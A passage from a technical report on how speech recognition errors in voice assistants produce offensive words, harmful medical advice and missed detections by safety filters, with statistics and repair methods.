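This list was still too broad, since "ho" is an insult in some contexts and part of Santa Claus's laugh in others. They therefore picked out 16 words that are unambiguously inappropriate for children and counted those separately. These are the totals over all channels:

| | YouTube captions | Amazon Transcribe |
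|---|---|---|
| Videos with any word on the full list | 2,768 (39%) | 3,672 (52%) |
| Count for the 16 worst words | 57 | 813 |
| Part of that count from Ryan's World | 9 | 383 |
| Part of that count from Sesame Street | 2 | 122 |

Amazon's count for the worst words is 14 times YouTube's. Ramesh and colleagues do not explain the gap. Google's recognizer may have made fewer such errors, or YouTube may have removed obscenities from its captions before publishing them, in which case the gap would be weak evidence of a difference between the recognizers. The paper labels both figures as counts of words, and one transcript can contain several, so the number of affected videos is probably lower. Ramesh and colleagues put that number at nearly one video in ten for the two recognizers together.

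The team randomly sampled 100 passages containing one of five highly inappropriate words to check whether anyone had said the word. Two annotators listened to the audio independently, and neither found a case where the speaker had. The likely causes of the errors included background music, baby talk, children's voices, non-native speakers, and songs and rhymes. Some videos contained no speech, but the recognizers still produced text for many of them, and some of that text was abusive.

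Amazon Transcribe gives each word a confidence score, and many of the offensive words had high scores. An assistant that asks the user to repeat a request only when confidence is low would therefore miss many of these errors.

For many of the videos, the offensive words may just be part of a transcript that was poor throughout. Ramesh and colleagues compared the two transcripts of each video and calculated the share of distinct words that occurred equally often in both. This share was above one half for only about 42 percent of the videos, although the measure is strict, because one error on a word counts as disagreement on that word. The team also published a set of 652 clips, which is better evidence that the offensive words were not just general noise. In these clips, the recognizers largely agreed on the surrounding words, and at least one of them still inserted an offensive word. In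 one example, "strong and brave like Heracles" became "strong and rape like Heracles".

The study covered captions, not voice assistants. A video contains far more words than a request, so the share of videos with offensive errors is a poor guide to the share of requests. If the videos averaged 1,000 words each, which is only a guess, Amazon's 813 offensive words would come to about one in 8,600 words, or one in 1,100 eight-word requests. At YouTube's rate, it would be about one in 15,000 requests. A child would also hear the word only if the assistant repeated it. But the speakers in the videos were often adults with good microphones, so errors might be more common when children talk across a room.

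### Newer evidence from Whisper

Nobody seems to have repeated the children's video study with current recognizers. The closest newer evidence is about text that OpenAI's Whisper invented. Koenecke and colleagues found 312 transcripts with invented text in their 2023 runs and sorted them by type of harm. Nineteen percent contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes about groups of people, 13 percent contained made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and 8 percent imitated an authority such as a newscaster or linked to a website. In one recording, a speaker described a girl calling her father to rescue a cat, and Whisper added "The others sat next to her and fondled her."

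Only the violent, sexual and stereotyping text is likely to offend a listener as an obscenity would. If 1.4 percent of transcripts contained invented text and 19 percent of those included text of this kind, it appeared in about one transcript in 400. The transcripts were of interviews with adults, many of whom had a language disorder, and were made with a version of Whisper that OpenAI has since updated.

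Whisper still invents text when nobody is speaking. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) tested it on 1,810 clips of room tone, music and other sounds without speech, and warns that the defect can spread because developers train other recognizers on Whisper's transcripts. But most of this text may be harmless. According to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, it often consists of repeated acknowledgements, phrases from subtitles, applause markers and imitations of animal sounds. A team therefore can't estimate the rate of offensive text from the rate of invented text, and needs to read a sample of what Whisper invents.

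### Apple's dictation and voicemail errors

In February 2025, videos showed the iPhone's dictation feature writing "Trump" when someone said "racist", then quickly correcting it. Apple told the Associated Press that an issue with its speech recognition model caused the error and that it was releasing a fix the same day (OPB, *Apple to fix iPhone dictation glitch*, 2025). It said that the model might display words with some phonetic overlap, and that other words containing an "r" had triggered the same error.

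Engadget's *iPhones are briefly changing 'racist' to 'Trump'* reproduced the error but doubted the explanation. The two words sound quite different, and the capital letter meant the phone had written the president's name rather than the ordinary noun. An AI expert who had worked on Siri suggested that an Apple employee might have played a "serious prank".

Part of Apple's account is plausible, because dictation software commonly displays a provisional guess and revises it as more audio arrives. That would explain why the wrong word vanished, but not why the guess was "Trump", when many common words sound more like "racist". Apple's statement and the videos don't show whether the cause was the training data, a faulty update or a deliberate change.

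The voicemail error looks more like ordinary misrecognition. A garage in Motherwell, Scotland, left Louise Littlejohn, 66, a voicemail inviting her to an event. Apple's transcription turned it into a text asking whether she had been "able to have sex" and then insulting her, according to BBC News' *Grandmother gets X-rated message after Apple AI fail*. Vice's *Apple AI Verbally Attacks Grandma, Calls Her a 'Piece of Shit'* attributes the error to the caller's Scottish accent and perhaps background noise, though this is a guess. Littlejohn found the message funny once she realized what had happened.

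The phone displayed the recognizer's text directly, so neither error came from an assistant's reply, and no later step could have made either one worse. An assistant that read the voicemail transcript aloud would have spoken the insult in its own voice.

### Innocent requests and explicit content

There seem to be press reports of innocent requests being matched to explicit songs or videos, but no published rate. The companies that run the catalogues could measure it fairly easily. They could record many children asking for a few hundred songs and stories, run the recordings through the recognizer and the catalogue search, and count the results that the catalogue marks as explicit. Repeating the search with the reference transcripts would show how many of these results came from recognition errors.

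The count would depend on how well the catalogue is labelled. A comedy track with a vulgar title may not be marked as explicit, so someone should also read the titles that the assistant would speak aloud.

### Medical questions in 2018

*Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants for Medical Information* (Bickmore, Trinh and colleagues, 2018) tested what people would do after asking Siri, Alexa or Google Assistant for medical advice. Between December 2017 and February 2018, 54 adults came to a laboratory in Boston. For each assistant, they received two problems about medicines and one emergency, and could ask in their own words as often as they liked for up to five minutes. They then said what they would do. A doctor and a pharmacist rated the worst harm each action could cause, from 0 (none) to 4 (death).

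The participants reported an action in only 168 of 394 tasks. Of those actions, 49 could have caused some harm and 27 could have caused death. The potentially harmful share was therefore 29 percent of completed tasks, or 12 percent of all tasks. The choice of denominator also changes the ranking of the assistants:

| Assistant | Tasks | No action reported | Potentially harmful | Harmful share of all tasks | Harmful share of completed tasks |
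|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 136 | 125 | 2 | 1% | 18% |
| Siri | 129 | 29 | 27 | 21% | 27% |
| Google Assistant | 129 | 72 | 20 | 16% | 35% |

Alexa looks much safer than the others across all tasks because it rarely gave an answer that anyone could act on. Siri's answers led to harmful actions most often overall, but an action based on Google Assistant's answer was more likely to be harmful. Alexa's harm rate of 18 percent is based on only 11 completed tasks.

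Bickmore and colleagues sorted 44 of the harmful cases by cause, but their categories undercount misrecognition. Only one category, with a single case, mentions it, yet their examples include another. One participant described a man who had clutched his chest and fallen, and Siri searched the web for "a guy Watertown in old is Jensen found out". The participant then asked what to do if "a guy falls down", and settled on advice for falls, such as keeping the man still. The raters judged that this could have been fatal. The researchers classified the case under users who drop details after the assistant fails, although the failure began with the recognizer.

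In another case, a participant who was taking the opioid OxyContin asked how many drinks would be safe. Siri set an alarm for ten in the evening, and the participant concluded that it was fine to drink until ten. The study classes this as incorrect information from the assistant. The cause could have been a speech recognition error, a misidentified intent or both.

One case in 44 is therefore a minimum, and the true share is unknown because the team didn't rerun the questions with correct transcripts. The study also excluded people whose first language was not English, after a pilot showed that the assistants misrecognized their speech extremely often. The harm figures, however, may be too high, because the team deliberately wrote problems that were too hard for the assistants of the time and the raters assumed the worst outcome. Assistants have changed so much since 2018 that these rates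 are not a reliable guide to current products.

*Do you understand the words that are comin outta my mouth?*, a study of how well assistants recognize the names of medicines, describes an early test of how four phone assistants responded to pleas for help such as "I am being abused" and "I want to commit suicide". Their responses were inconsistent and incomplete. Researchers read the statements from a script, so the test is weak evidence of how well an assistant would recognize the words of someone who was crying or whispering.

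### Later studies of medical advice

Other teams later asked assistants about vaccines, first aid, addiction, postpartum depression and other subjects. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) summarizes ten such studies, in which 8 to 86 percent of answers were incorrect. The range is wide because the studies used different questions, assistants and definitions of a correct answer. They confirm that bad answers were common, but they did not exactly repeat the 2018 test. *Responses of Conversational Agents to Health and Lifestyle Prompts* cites a systematic review which found that research on such systems in health care measured health outcomes poorly.

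The 2021 paper adds an experiment on what people do when they learn that the assistant misrecognized them. Thirty-two adults read four questions about medicines to a simulated assistant, which repeated each question and then gave advice that clinicians had judged harmful. Half of the repetitions were accurate, and the other half contained errors that Siri had made in the earlier study. For example, a person taking the blood thinner Coumadin asked whether ginseng was safe, and the assistant repeated that the person was "calling to check in Cumberland".

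Participants said they would follow the harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases (52 percent) after an accurate repetition and in 21 of 64 (33 percent) after a garbled one. Hearing the error made people more careful. An accurate repetition may even have made them more confident in bad advice. The participants were reading invented problems from a script, and might take more care with their own health.

### Safety filters that receive a faulty transcript

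A safety filter checks a request or a reply and blocks it if it seems harmful. In a cascade, the filter usually receives the user's words as a transcript. If the recognizer transcribes "crab" as "crap", a filter based on a word list may block a child's question about sea animals. If the recognizer misses the word that made a request dangerous, the filter may let the request through.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe (2026) measured how faulty transcripts affect the detection of harm. LALM stands for large audio-language model, another name for a speech LLM. They started with 100 harmless synthetic conversations of 3 to 10 turns. GPT-4o rewrote one turn at a time to make it unsafe, and a speech synthesizer read the new turn in the original speaker's voice. The unsafe turns covered eight categories, including hate, violence and self-harm, at five levels of severity. This produced 24,000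 conversations, each with one unsafe turn. Several models then rated each conversation from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe).

If s₀ is the average rating of the harmless conversations and s₁ to s₅ are the averages at the five levels of severity, then

sensitivity = the smallest of (s₀ − s₁), (s₀ − s₂), …, (s₀ − s₅)

A sensitivity of 0.4 means that harmful conversations score 0.4 lower than harmless ones on average at the level where the judge separates them least. It is not the share of harmful conversations that the judge catches.

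The most sensitive judge was Llama-3.1-8B, which works from text alone. Its results depended heavily on where the text came from:

| Transcript | WER on unsafe turns | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | – | 0.457 |
| Whisper Large | 1.95% | 0.282 |
| Whisper Base | 5.27% | 0.288 |

With Whisper Large, about two words in 100 were wrong and the judge lost 38 percent of its sensitivity. Suppose a filter blocks anything rated below 0.55, and harmless conversations average 0.90. Harmful conversations at the hardest level to detect would average 0.44 with the correct text, which the filter would block. With Whisper's text, they would average 0.62, which it would let through.

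Ivry and Watanabe suggest that a few words carry most of the evidence of harm, so a small number of errors can erase it. This is consistent with the judge doing no worse on Whisper Base's transcripts than on Whisper Large's, even though Whisper Base made more than twice as many errors. But the loss is surprisingly large for so few wrong words, and differences in punctuation or in how turns were divided may have contributed. Giving the judge the correct words in Whisper's format would show how much these differences contributed.

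Speech LLMs that received the audio did not solve the problem. Audio Flamingo 3, the best of the first three tested, reached a sensitivity of 0.280, about the same as Llama with Whisper's transcripts. Among models added later, faulty transcripts lowered sensitivity in some cases and raised it in others. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given only text, fell from 0.08 with correct text to 0.015 with Whisper Large's transcripts. MiniCPM-o rose from −0.127 to 0.226. The negative value means that, with correct text, it rated at least one level of harmful conversation as safer than the harmless ones. A team therefore has to test a filter on transcripts from the recognizer it will use, because neither the filter's score on correct text nor the recognizer's WER predicts the result.

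All of this concerns harm that a filter misses. Rates of wrongful refusal caused by recognition errors don't seem to be available, but Ramesh and colleagues' counts suggest that a word-list filter could cause many wrongful refusals. Nearly one in ten children's videos had one of the worst words in a transcript, and nobody had said those words in the 100 passages checked.

### Deciding what counts as offensive

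Word lists need few resources and give the same result every time, but they flag harmless replies and miss offensive ones. Ramesh and colleagues started from two lists that both include "gay" and "queer", and the field study behind one of the lists dates from the early 1990s. The researchers argue that experts should revise such lists. Word lists also miss replies that are offensive only in context, such as a cheerful answer to news about a hospice or a question to a four-year-old about what she is wearing.

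Human raters can take the meaning into account. Ivry and Watanabe had five people listen to 160 of their conversations. The raters recognized 97 percent of the harmful ones, including 90 percent of those at the mildest level and all of those at the three most severe levels. But on average they also marked 15 percent of the harmless conversations as unsafe.

That error rate becomes a serious problem when offensive replies are rare. If 10 of 10,000 replies were offensive, a rater with these error rates would find nearly all 10 but also flag about 1,500 harmless ones. If five raters made independent mistakes, requiring three of them to agree would cut the false alarms to about 280. Their mistakes are probably not independent, since an ambiguous remark is likely to mislead several people, so someone still has to review the flagged replies. The 15 percent false alarm rate may be lower in practice,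 because most conversations in that test were harmful and the raters may have come to expect harm.

A model can judge far more replies than people can, but its judgments depend on how the tester words the prompt. In Ivry and Watanabe's tests, changing the prompt alone shifted sensitivity by up to 0.4. Llama's judgments also varied greatly with the position of the harmful turn in the conversation. A tester should choose one prompt before the test and keep it, compare the model's judgments with those of human raters on a sample, and check the model on each category of harm, since it can do well on average and still fail in one.

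The judge, whether a person or a model, should receive the reference transcript of the request, not the recognizer's. For a cascade, the tester should also give the judge the exact text of the assistant's reply, because transcribing the spoken answer would add new recognition errors to the test.

Whether a reply is offensive or harmful also depends on who hears it. An explicit song is fine for an adult who asked for it by name, but playing it for a child who asked for a lullaby is a serious failure. In medicine the context can matter even more. One of Bickmore and colleagues' problems concerned a headache in someone who had asthma and took a blood thinner. The assistant's answer listed aspirin and similar painkillers, which are ordinary advice for most adults but potentially dangerous for this person. Rating instructions should therefore state the listener's age, the request and any relevant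 circumstances, and the results should give separate rates for children and adults. A severity scale like the one in the 2018 medical study also ensures that a mild swear word counts less than advice that could kill someone.

### What no offensive replies in 10,000 tests can show

Suppose a team tests 10,000 requests and finds no offensive reply. The true rate may still be above zero. If each reply has a probability p of being offensive and the replies are independent, the chance of finding none in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

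(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

If 10,000 tests produce no offensive replies, the upper bound on the rate is 0.03 percent. For an assistant that handles a million requests a day, that result is consistent with up to 300 offensive replies a day. To lower the bound to one a day, the team would need about three million tests without an offensive reply.

If the team finds one offensive reply, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 470 a day in this example. If it finds two, the bound is about 6.3/n. The same calculation applies to small samples in published work. Ramesh and colleagues' annotators found no spoken obscenity in 100 passages, so up to 3 percent of such passages might still contain one. When Koenecke and colleagues retested Whisper in December 2023, 1 of 250 sampled segments had newly invented text. The upper bound for that result is 1.9 percent, higher than the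 1.4 percent they had measured in the spring, so this sample alone could not show that Whisper had improved. Their separate retest of the segments that had failed before is much stronger evidence.

The bound assumes that the judge catches every offensive reply. If it catches only 80 percent, the bound for 10,000 clean tests rises from 0.03 to about 0.0375 percent, or 375 offensive replies a day. The bound also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real user requests. Ten thousand requests from 50 people, or 10,000 questions about the weather, would justify much less confidence.

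Testers can find more failures by concentrating on risky requests, but they then have to weight the results by how common each type of request is. Suppose children's requests for music make up 2 percent of a million daily requests. A team runs 5,000 tests on these and finds 5 offensive replies, a rate of 0.1 percent, or about 20 a day. It runs another 5,000 tests on everything else and finds none, which gives an upper bound of 0.06 percent of 980,000 requests, or nearly 590 offensive replies a day. The targeted tests found a problem that engineers can fix, but the team still can't conclude that offensive replies are rare overall.

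## Choosing repairs and checking that they work

Engineers can repair an assistant at any stage, and the stage that failed first isn't always the best one to change. A repair also affects requests that the assistant already handled well, so a team has to measure the errors the repair adds as well as the ones it removes.

### Adapting the recognizer

The most direct repair is to train the recognizer further on recordings like those it will receive. Villatoro-Tello, Madikeri and colleagues did this in *Effectiveness of Text, Acoustic, and Lattice-Based Representations in Spoken Language Understanding Tasks* (2022), where they trained XLSR-53, a multilingual speech model, on the spoken requests in SLURP. The word error rate on the test recordings fell from 34.4 to 15.5 percent.

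They also tried several changes to the intent classifier, so the repairs can be compared. One version received a word confusion network, which lists the competing words at each position in a request with their probabilities. The table gives intent accuracy in percent. Accuracy was 85 percent with correct text throughout.

| Classifier | Original recognizer | Adapted recognizer |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on reference transcripts | 69 | 80 |
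| Trained on the recognizer's transcripts | 73 | 83 |
| Given word confusion networks | 68 | 79 |
| Given the transcript and the audio | 74 | 83 |

Adapting the recognizer added 9 to 11 points in every row, while the best change to the classifier added 5. The gain may be smaller in a product, because the recordings used for adaptation came from the same collection as the test recordings. Adaptation can bias a recognizer toward the voices and phrases it was adapted to, so a team should also test it on other speech.

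### Correcting the transcript

Another option is to have a language model correct the transcript before later steps use it. Ramesh and colleagues tried this on offensive words that recognizers had put into transcripts of children's videos. They hid each offensive word, listed words with similar spelling, and had a language model choose the one that best fitted the rest of the passage. For "crap", the candidates might include "crab" and "craft".

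Megatron, the best of five models, restored the right word in 28 percent of the YouTube errors and 25 percent of the Amazon errors. When the candidates were words that sounded similar, it restored only about 11 percent. The test excluded errors that needed more than a one-word fix, so the success rate across all the offensive errors would probably be lower. The right word was among the model's top five predictions about 40 percent of the time, which would help a person editing captions but not an assistant that has to answer immediately.

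The model also put offensive words back in. Its top guess was a taboo word in 17 percent of the YouTube cases and 15 percent of the Amazon cases. Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the models learned mostly from text for adults. A model called BERT ranked "porn" above "corn" as the word to follow "I love".

Removing taboo words from the candidates would prevent this, but the model could still choose an inoffensive but wrong word. In one video, the recognizer turned "super buster quest" into "super bastard quest", and the model proposed replacing "bastard" with "stars". That would remove the offensive word, but a search for the title would still fail, and the error would be harder to notice.

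A correction model can also change words that were already right, which engineers call overcorrection. Rare names are most at risk because the model favors likely wording. For example, it might change a correctly recognized "Wynken, Blynken and Nod" to "winking, blinking and nod".

Whether correction helps overall depends on how many errors the transcript had to begin with. Let e be the share of words that are wrong, f the share of those that the model fixes, and d the share of correct words that it damages. Correction reduces the number of wrong words only if

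e × f > (1 − e) × d

Suppose a model fixes 30 percent of the errors in a transcript. If 5 percent of the words are wrong, the model must damage less than 1.6 percent of the correct words to reduce the total number of errors. If 20 percent are wrong, the limit rises to 7.5 percent. The same model can therefore improve noisy transcripts and make good ones worse.

Even strong language models have trouble restoring words missing from the recognizer's transcripts. In 2026, Peng and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the recognizer's four most probable transcripts and asked it for a corrected version. The word error rate fell from 4.23 to 3.78 percent on newspaper sentences read aloud, but only from 17.57 to 17.08 percent on noisy business calls. They explain that in noise the right words were often missing from all four transcripts, so the model had nothing to recover them from.

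### Training the classifier on faulty transcripts

Developers can instead leave the transcript alone and train the intent classifier to tolerate its errors. The simplest way is to add the recognizer's transcripts to the training data, each labeled with the intent of what the user actually said. A classifier trained this way can learn that "by the first item" usually means "buy the first item".

Ruan, Nechaev and colleagues, in *Towards an ASR error robust Spoken Language Understanding System*, an Amazon study from 2020, added a penalty for giving different answers to the two versions of a request. If p is the set of probabilities the classifier gives the intents from the faulty transcript, and q the set it gives them from the correct one, the penalty is

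D = p₁ log(p₁/q₁) + p₂ log(p₂/q₂) + … + pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ)

D is zero when the two sets are the same and grows as they diverge. In training, the classifier minimizes its error on the correct text plus 40 times D. These are the changes in F1 on Alexa data, relative to a classifier trained only on reference transcripts:

| Training | On correct text | On the recognizer's transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of transcript | 0% | +1.76% |
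| Only the recognizer's transcripts | −3.76% | +1.41% |
| Reference transcripts plus the penalty | +0.88% | +4.41% |

Ruan and colleagues call a classifier more robust only if it improves on faulty transcripts and gets no worse on correct ones. The classifier in the second row fails this test because it adapted to one recognizer's mistakes and became less accurate on correct text. But in Villatoro-Tello and colleagues' study, training only on the recognizer's transcripts left accuracy on correct text about the same.

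Nechaev, Ruan and Kiss (2021), in *Towards NLU Model Robustness to ASR Errors at Scale*, tested the simplest method, adding the recognizer's transcripts to the training data, on five kinds of classifier. This reduced errors in interpreting misrecognized requests by 4 to 8 percent, but by only 3 to 4 percent on later data from a better recognizer. In the test on the older data, the simplest classifier also made 14 percent more errors on correct text.

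Some of the added training examples have misleading labels. If a user says "bye iphone" and the recognizer transcribes it as "buy a phone", the original label teaches the classifier that a request to buy a phone is a goodbye. Nechaev and colleagues reduced the damage by dropping transcripts with very low confidence scores. They also found that the benefit does not last. A classifier trained on transcripts from a recognizer about half a year older did slightly worse overall on the new recognizer's transcripts than one trained without recognizer transcripts. They therefore recommend refreshing the training data regularly.

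### Reading the whole N-best list

A classifier can also use all of the recognizer's candidate transcripts instead of just the first. In *ASR N-Best Fusion Nets*, Liu, Li and colleagues at Amazon described such a system for Alexa. It converts up to five transcripts into lists of numbers, detects patterns across them, and picks one of 22 domains, or broad topics, such as music. They reported that it made 21.71 percent fewer domain errors than a baseline trained on reference transcripts.

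That figure covers only 37,100 requests, out of 900,000 in the test set, that the recognizer had transcribed wrongly and the baseline had then misclassified. On such a set, a new system can fix errors but cannot make any new ones. Even choosing one of the candidate transcripts at random looks good by this measure:

| Method | Selected failures fixed | Change in error rate on all requests |
|---|---|---|
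| Baseline given a random transcript from the list | 15.25% | +2.66 points |
| Classifier trained on and given the top transcript | 17.14% | −0.23 points |
| Classifier given the whole list | 21.71% | −0.24 points |

The new classifier, which read the recognizer's list of possible transcripts, fixed about 8,050 of the 37,100 failures. But the net gain over all 173,000 misrecognized requests was about 3,360, so it must have failed on roughly 4,700 requests that the baseline had got right. Over the full test set, the net gain fell to about 2,160. A classifier trained on the recognizer's top transcripts did almost as well without using the rest of the list.

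Word confusion networks are appealing for the same reason. In an example from Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, the most probable words at each position read "my trained to league is", but the network also contains "train", "las" and "vegas". In their summary, they claim a relative improvement of 5.5 percent from such networks. That figure seems to come from comparing a network from the adapted recognizer, with an F1 of 0.77, with a single transcript from the unadapted one, with an F1 of 0.73. The single transcript from the adapted recognizer scored 0.84, higher than the network's 0.77. But the classifiers also had different designs, so the study doesn't show that the extra words caused the lower score.

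### Placing similar-sounding words together

Classifiers represent each word as a list of numbers, usually with similar numbers for words with similar meanings. In *Spoken Language Intent Detection using Confusion2Vec*, Shivakumar, Yang and Georgiou (2019) also gave similar numbers to words that a recognizer tends to confuse. If "buy" and "by" have similar numbers, replacing one with the other changes the classifier's input less.

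They tested this on air travel questions from the ATIS dataset, using a recognizer with a word error rate of 18.5 percent. The table shows the percentage of wrong intents.

| Word representation | Correct text | Faulty transcripts | Faulty transcripts, also used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.90 | 8.17 | 6.94 |
| Word2vec | 2.69 | 8.06 | 5.49 |
| Confusion2vec | 2.46 | 6.38 | 4.70 |

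Confusion2vec was the best of the three on faulty transcripts, but GloVe did better on correct text. Confusion2vec may make words such as "fifteen" and "fifty" harder to tell apart when the recognizer gets them right. Its gain is also small, since the difference between 8.06 and 6.38 percent is 15 of the 893 test questions. For the word2vec classifier, training on faulty transcripts helped more than switching to Confusion2vec, and the two methods worked best together.

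These methods date from when assistants depended on small classifiers, which are still useful. In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied a smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people in German-speaking countries. They trained small classifiers on transcripts of requests that the assistant had failed to interpret, and compared them with three small LLMs that had no such training. The best classifier had an F1 of 81.0 at choosing which of the assistant's functions a request needed, and the best LLM had 72.7. The classifier took about 40 milliseconds and the LLMs at least 200. A larger LLM, or one trained on the same transcripts, might close the gap in F1.

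### When to ask and when to act

No classifier will always be right, so the assistant also needs a rule for when to check with the user. Let p be the chance that its interpretation is wrong, H the cost of a wrong action, and Q the cost of asking. If the assistant acts at once, the expected cost is p × H. If it asks, the cost is Q, whether or not the question was needed. It should therefore ask when

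p × H > Q, or p > Q/H

Suppose a question causes the user 1 unit of annoyance and switching the wrong lamp causes 2. The assistant should then ask only if it is more than 50 percent likely to be wrong. Having to send back a wrong purchase might cause 100 units, so the assistant should ask before buying if the chance of error is more than 1 percent. With a 10 percent chance of error, the expected annoyance from acting without asking is 0.2 units for the lamp and 10 for the purchase, so the assistant should switch the lamp and ask about the purchase.

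The rule assumes that p is accurate. Testers can check this by collecting requests that the assistant rated 90 percent likely to be right and seeing whether about 90 percent were. An error in p matters most when mistakes are serious. If the assistant puts the chance of a wrong purchase at 0.5 percent and the real figure is 5 percent, it will buy without asking, at an expected cost of 5 units, when asking would have cost 1.

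It also assumes that asking resolves the doubt. If the action would still be wrong with probability r after the user's answer, the assistant should ask only when

(p − r) × H > Q

In 2018, a family's background conversation triggered an Echo, which then interpreted more of the conversation as answers to its questions, so asking hardly helped. In such a case, the device should either require confirmation that background talk cannot supply, such as a tap on a phone, or do nothing.

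Confidence scores are a weak way to detect recognition errors. Peng and colleagues compared a standard confidence measure with small neural networks that they had trained to find errors from the recognizer's internal state. With both set to raise false alarms at about the same rate, the confidence measure found 24 percent of the wrong words in clear recordings of business calls, and the networks found 58 percent. On accented speech, the figures were 13 and 39 percent. Confidence scores also cannot flag words that the recognizer left out, because each score is attached to a word in the transcript. Peng and colleagues trained a separate detector for omitted words.

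Even the better detector would lead the assistant to ask many needless questions. On the business calls, it wrongly flagged 4 percent of the correct words. If these false alarms were independent, about 28 percent of perfectly transcribed eight-word requests would contain at least one. On accented speech, where it wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of the correct words, the share would be about 9 percent. An assistant that applies the rule based on how serious a mistake would be would ignore most of these flags for a request to control a lamp and act on them for a purchase.

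### Questions that fit the cause

The question a voice assistant should ask depends on why recognition failed. If noise covered a word, the user can repeat it or move somewhere quieter. If the sound was clear but the recognizer didn't have the word in its vocabulary or couldn't handle the accent, repeating the word may produce the same error, and spelling or rephrasing it is more useful. Peng and colleagues built a system that flags errors, estimates their cause and has GPT-5.2 ask up to three questions. GPT-5.2 can change only the flagged words, which limits overcorrection but leaves unflagged errors in place.

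The table compares the system's WER with that of the single correction from the four most probable transcripts.

| Speech | Original transcript | Correction by GPT-5.2 | Up to three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper sentences read aloud | 4.23% | 3.78% | 3.77% |
| Indian-accented English | 6.08% | 5.84% | 4.72% |
| Noisy business calls | 17.57% | 17.08% | 12.12% |

On clear read speech, asking the user questions was no better than a correction that takes none of the user's time. In noise, only the questions recovered words missing from the candidate transcripts. In a separate test with distorted speech, clarifying the transcripts raised the score of a language model's answers from 72 to 83 out of 100, compared with 86 for the correct text.

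The users were all simulated. Another copy of GPT-5.2, which had the correct request, answered the questions, and a speech synthesizer read its answers in a clear voice. When the team gave the synthetic voice an Indian accent like the original speaker's, the final WER was 5.15 percent instead of 4.72, so about a third of the improvement disappeared. They did not report a similar test with noisy answers, although someone in a noisy kitchen would answer in the same noise.

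GPT-5.2 rated about 60 percent of 141 questions effective at getting the missing information. Questions about omitted words were especially poor, since those words were absent from the system's transcript. In one failure, a user who had said "we were dunzo" spelled out D-U-N-Z-O, and the system still wrote "Zoe".

Asking a question about an error may matter more than identifying its cause. On the noisy calls, requests for which the system named the wrong cause still improved about 60 percent as much as correctly diagnosed ones. Requests with errors that the system failed to flag didn't improve, because the system never asked about them. Detecting more errors would therefore probably help more than diagnosing them better.

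### Fallback replies

When an assistant cannot interpret a request, it usually gives a fallback reply, such as "Sorry, could you rephrase that?" Schneider and colleagues examined six months of these failures from more than 500 users of the smartwatch assistant. The assistant gave a fallback reply to 6 to 7 percent of all requests. After the team removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, several people labelled the remaining 3,030 utterances from the transcripts.

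| Utterance | Share | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Not meant for the assistant | 70.6% | Stay silent |
| Clear request that the assistant could serve | 24.1% | Carry it out |
| Clear request that it could not serve | 3.4% | Explain the limit |
| Unclear request, or several at once | 1.9% | Ask |

Only 24 percent were clear requests that the assistant could serve, and only 2 percent needed a clarifying question. Asking every user to rephrase would usually be wrong, and the assistant would often be interrupting a conversation or responding to a television. Many of the clear requests contained recognition errors that a person could easily correct. One user asked for "maximale Lautstärke" (maximum volume), which the recognizer transcribed as "dezimale Lautstärke" (decimal volume).

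The shares are based on distinct utterances, so a phrase that the watch picked up a hundred times counted only once. When the team used a classifier to label all 7,857 original records, the share of unintended speech was even higher. The labels are informed guesses, because nobody could ask the users what they had meant.

Staying silent when speech seems unintended risks ignoring a real request. The classifier with the best F1 for separating real requests from unintended speech kept 90 percent of the real ones, and 81 percent of what it kept was real. At those rates, it would drop about 89 of the 892 real requests in the set and let through about 190 of the 2,138 unintended utterances. Missing a request to switch off a reminder is a small nuisance, but this watch also places emergency calls. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that their scores treat all errors alike, although a missed emergency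 would be far more serious. They also did not measure whether the chosen responses solved the users' problems.

The ask-or-act rule can include silence as a third choice. If u is the chance that nobody addressed the assistant and M is the harm from ignoring a real request, the expected harm from silence is (1 − u) × M. When u is 90 percent, the expected harm is 0.2 units for a request with M = 2 and 100 units for an emergency with M = 1,000. A watch that detects a possible call for help should therefore ask, even if the sound is probably from a television drama.

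### Filters, child profiles and confirmation

An output filter is the last chance to prevent an offensive reply. It checks the reply just before the assistant speaks or acts, and blocks offensive content or replaces it with something harmless. It works no matter which earlier stage failed, but it needs to check the titles the assistant will read aloud as well as the songs and videos it will play.

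A word list needs pruning before use, because the lists Ramesh and colleagues started with include "chicken", "pig", "fairy" and "nuts". Because offensive replies are rare, even an accurate filter may block more harmless replies than offensive ones.

An offensive word in the transcript may be the recognizer's mistake, so the assistant should not refuse immediately. It can first search the N-best list for a similar candidate that doesn't contain the offensive word. If there is none, it can ask the user to repeat the request.

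A child profile can turn on stricter settings, such as blocking explicit songs and purchases. It can also make the recognizer favor "crab" over "crap" when the two fit the sound about equally well. But it protects a child only when it is active. Ramesh and colleagues found in 2022 that the YouTube Kids app blocked searches for three of five highly offensive words and hid most English subtitles, including many with obscenities that no one had said. The same videos still had subtitles on ordinary YouTube, which many children also use. A shared smart speaker has a similar weakness if it cannot detect that a child is speaking, so a household with young children may need the strict settings as the default.

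The profile check also has to come before the first spoken word, which did not happen in the Alexa+ case of 2026.

Asking for confirmation suits adults who may want an explicit song, and actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a message. When the toddler asked for "Digger, Digger", however, Alexa's request for confirmation repeated the explicit words. The assistant could instead say that the best match is marked explicit and ask whether to play it, without reading the title. With a child profile active, it should choose something else.

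For messages and purchases, the confirmation question should repeat key details, such as the recipient, the item and the price. A user who hears the wrong address, "fifty Oak Street", can correct it, but would not learn of the mistake from "Shall I place the order?" However, the 2021 experiment with garbled medical questions showed that people do not catch every error.

### Checking a repair

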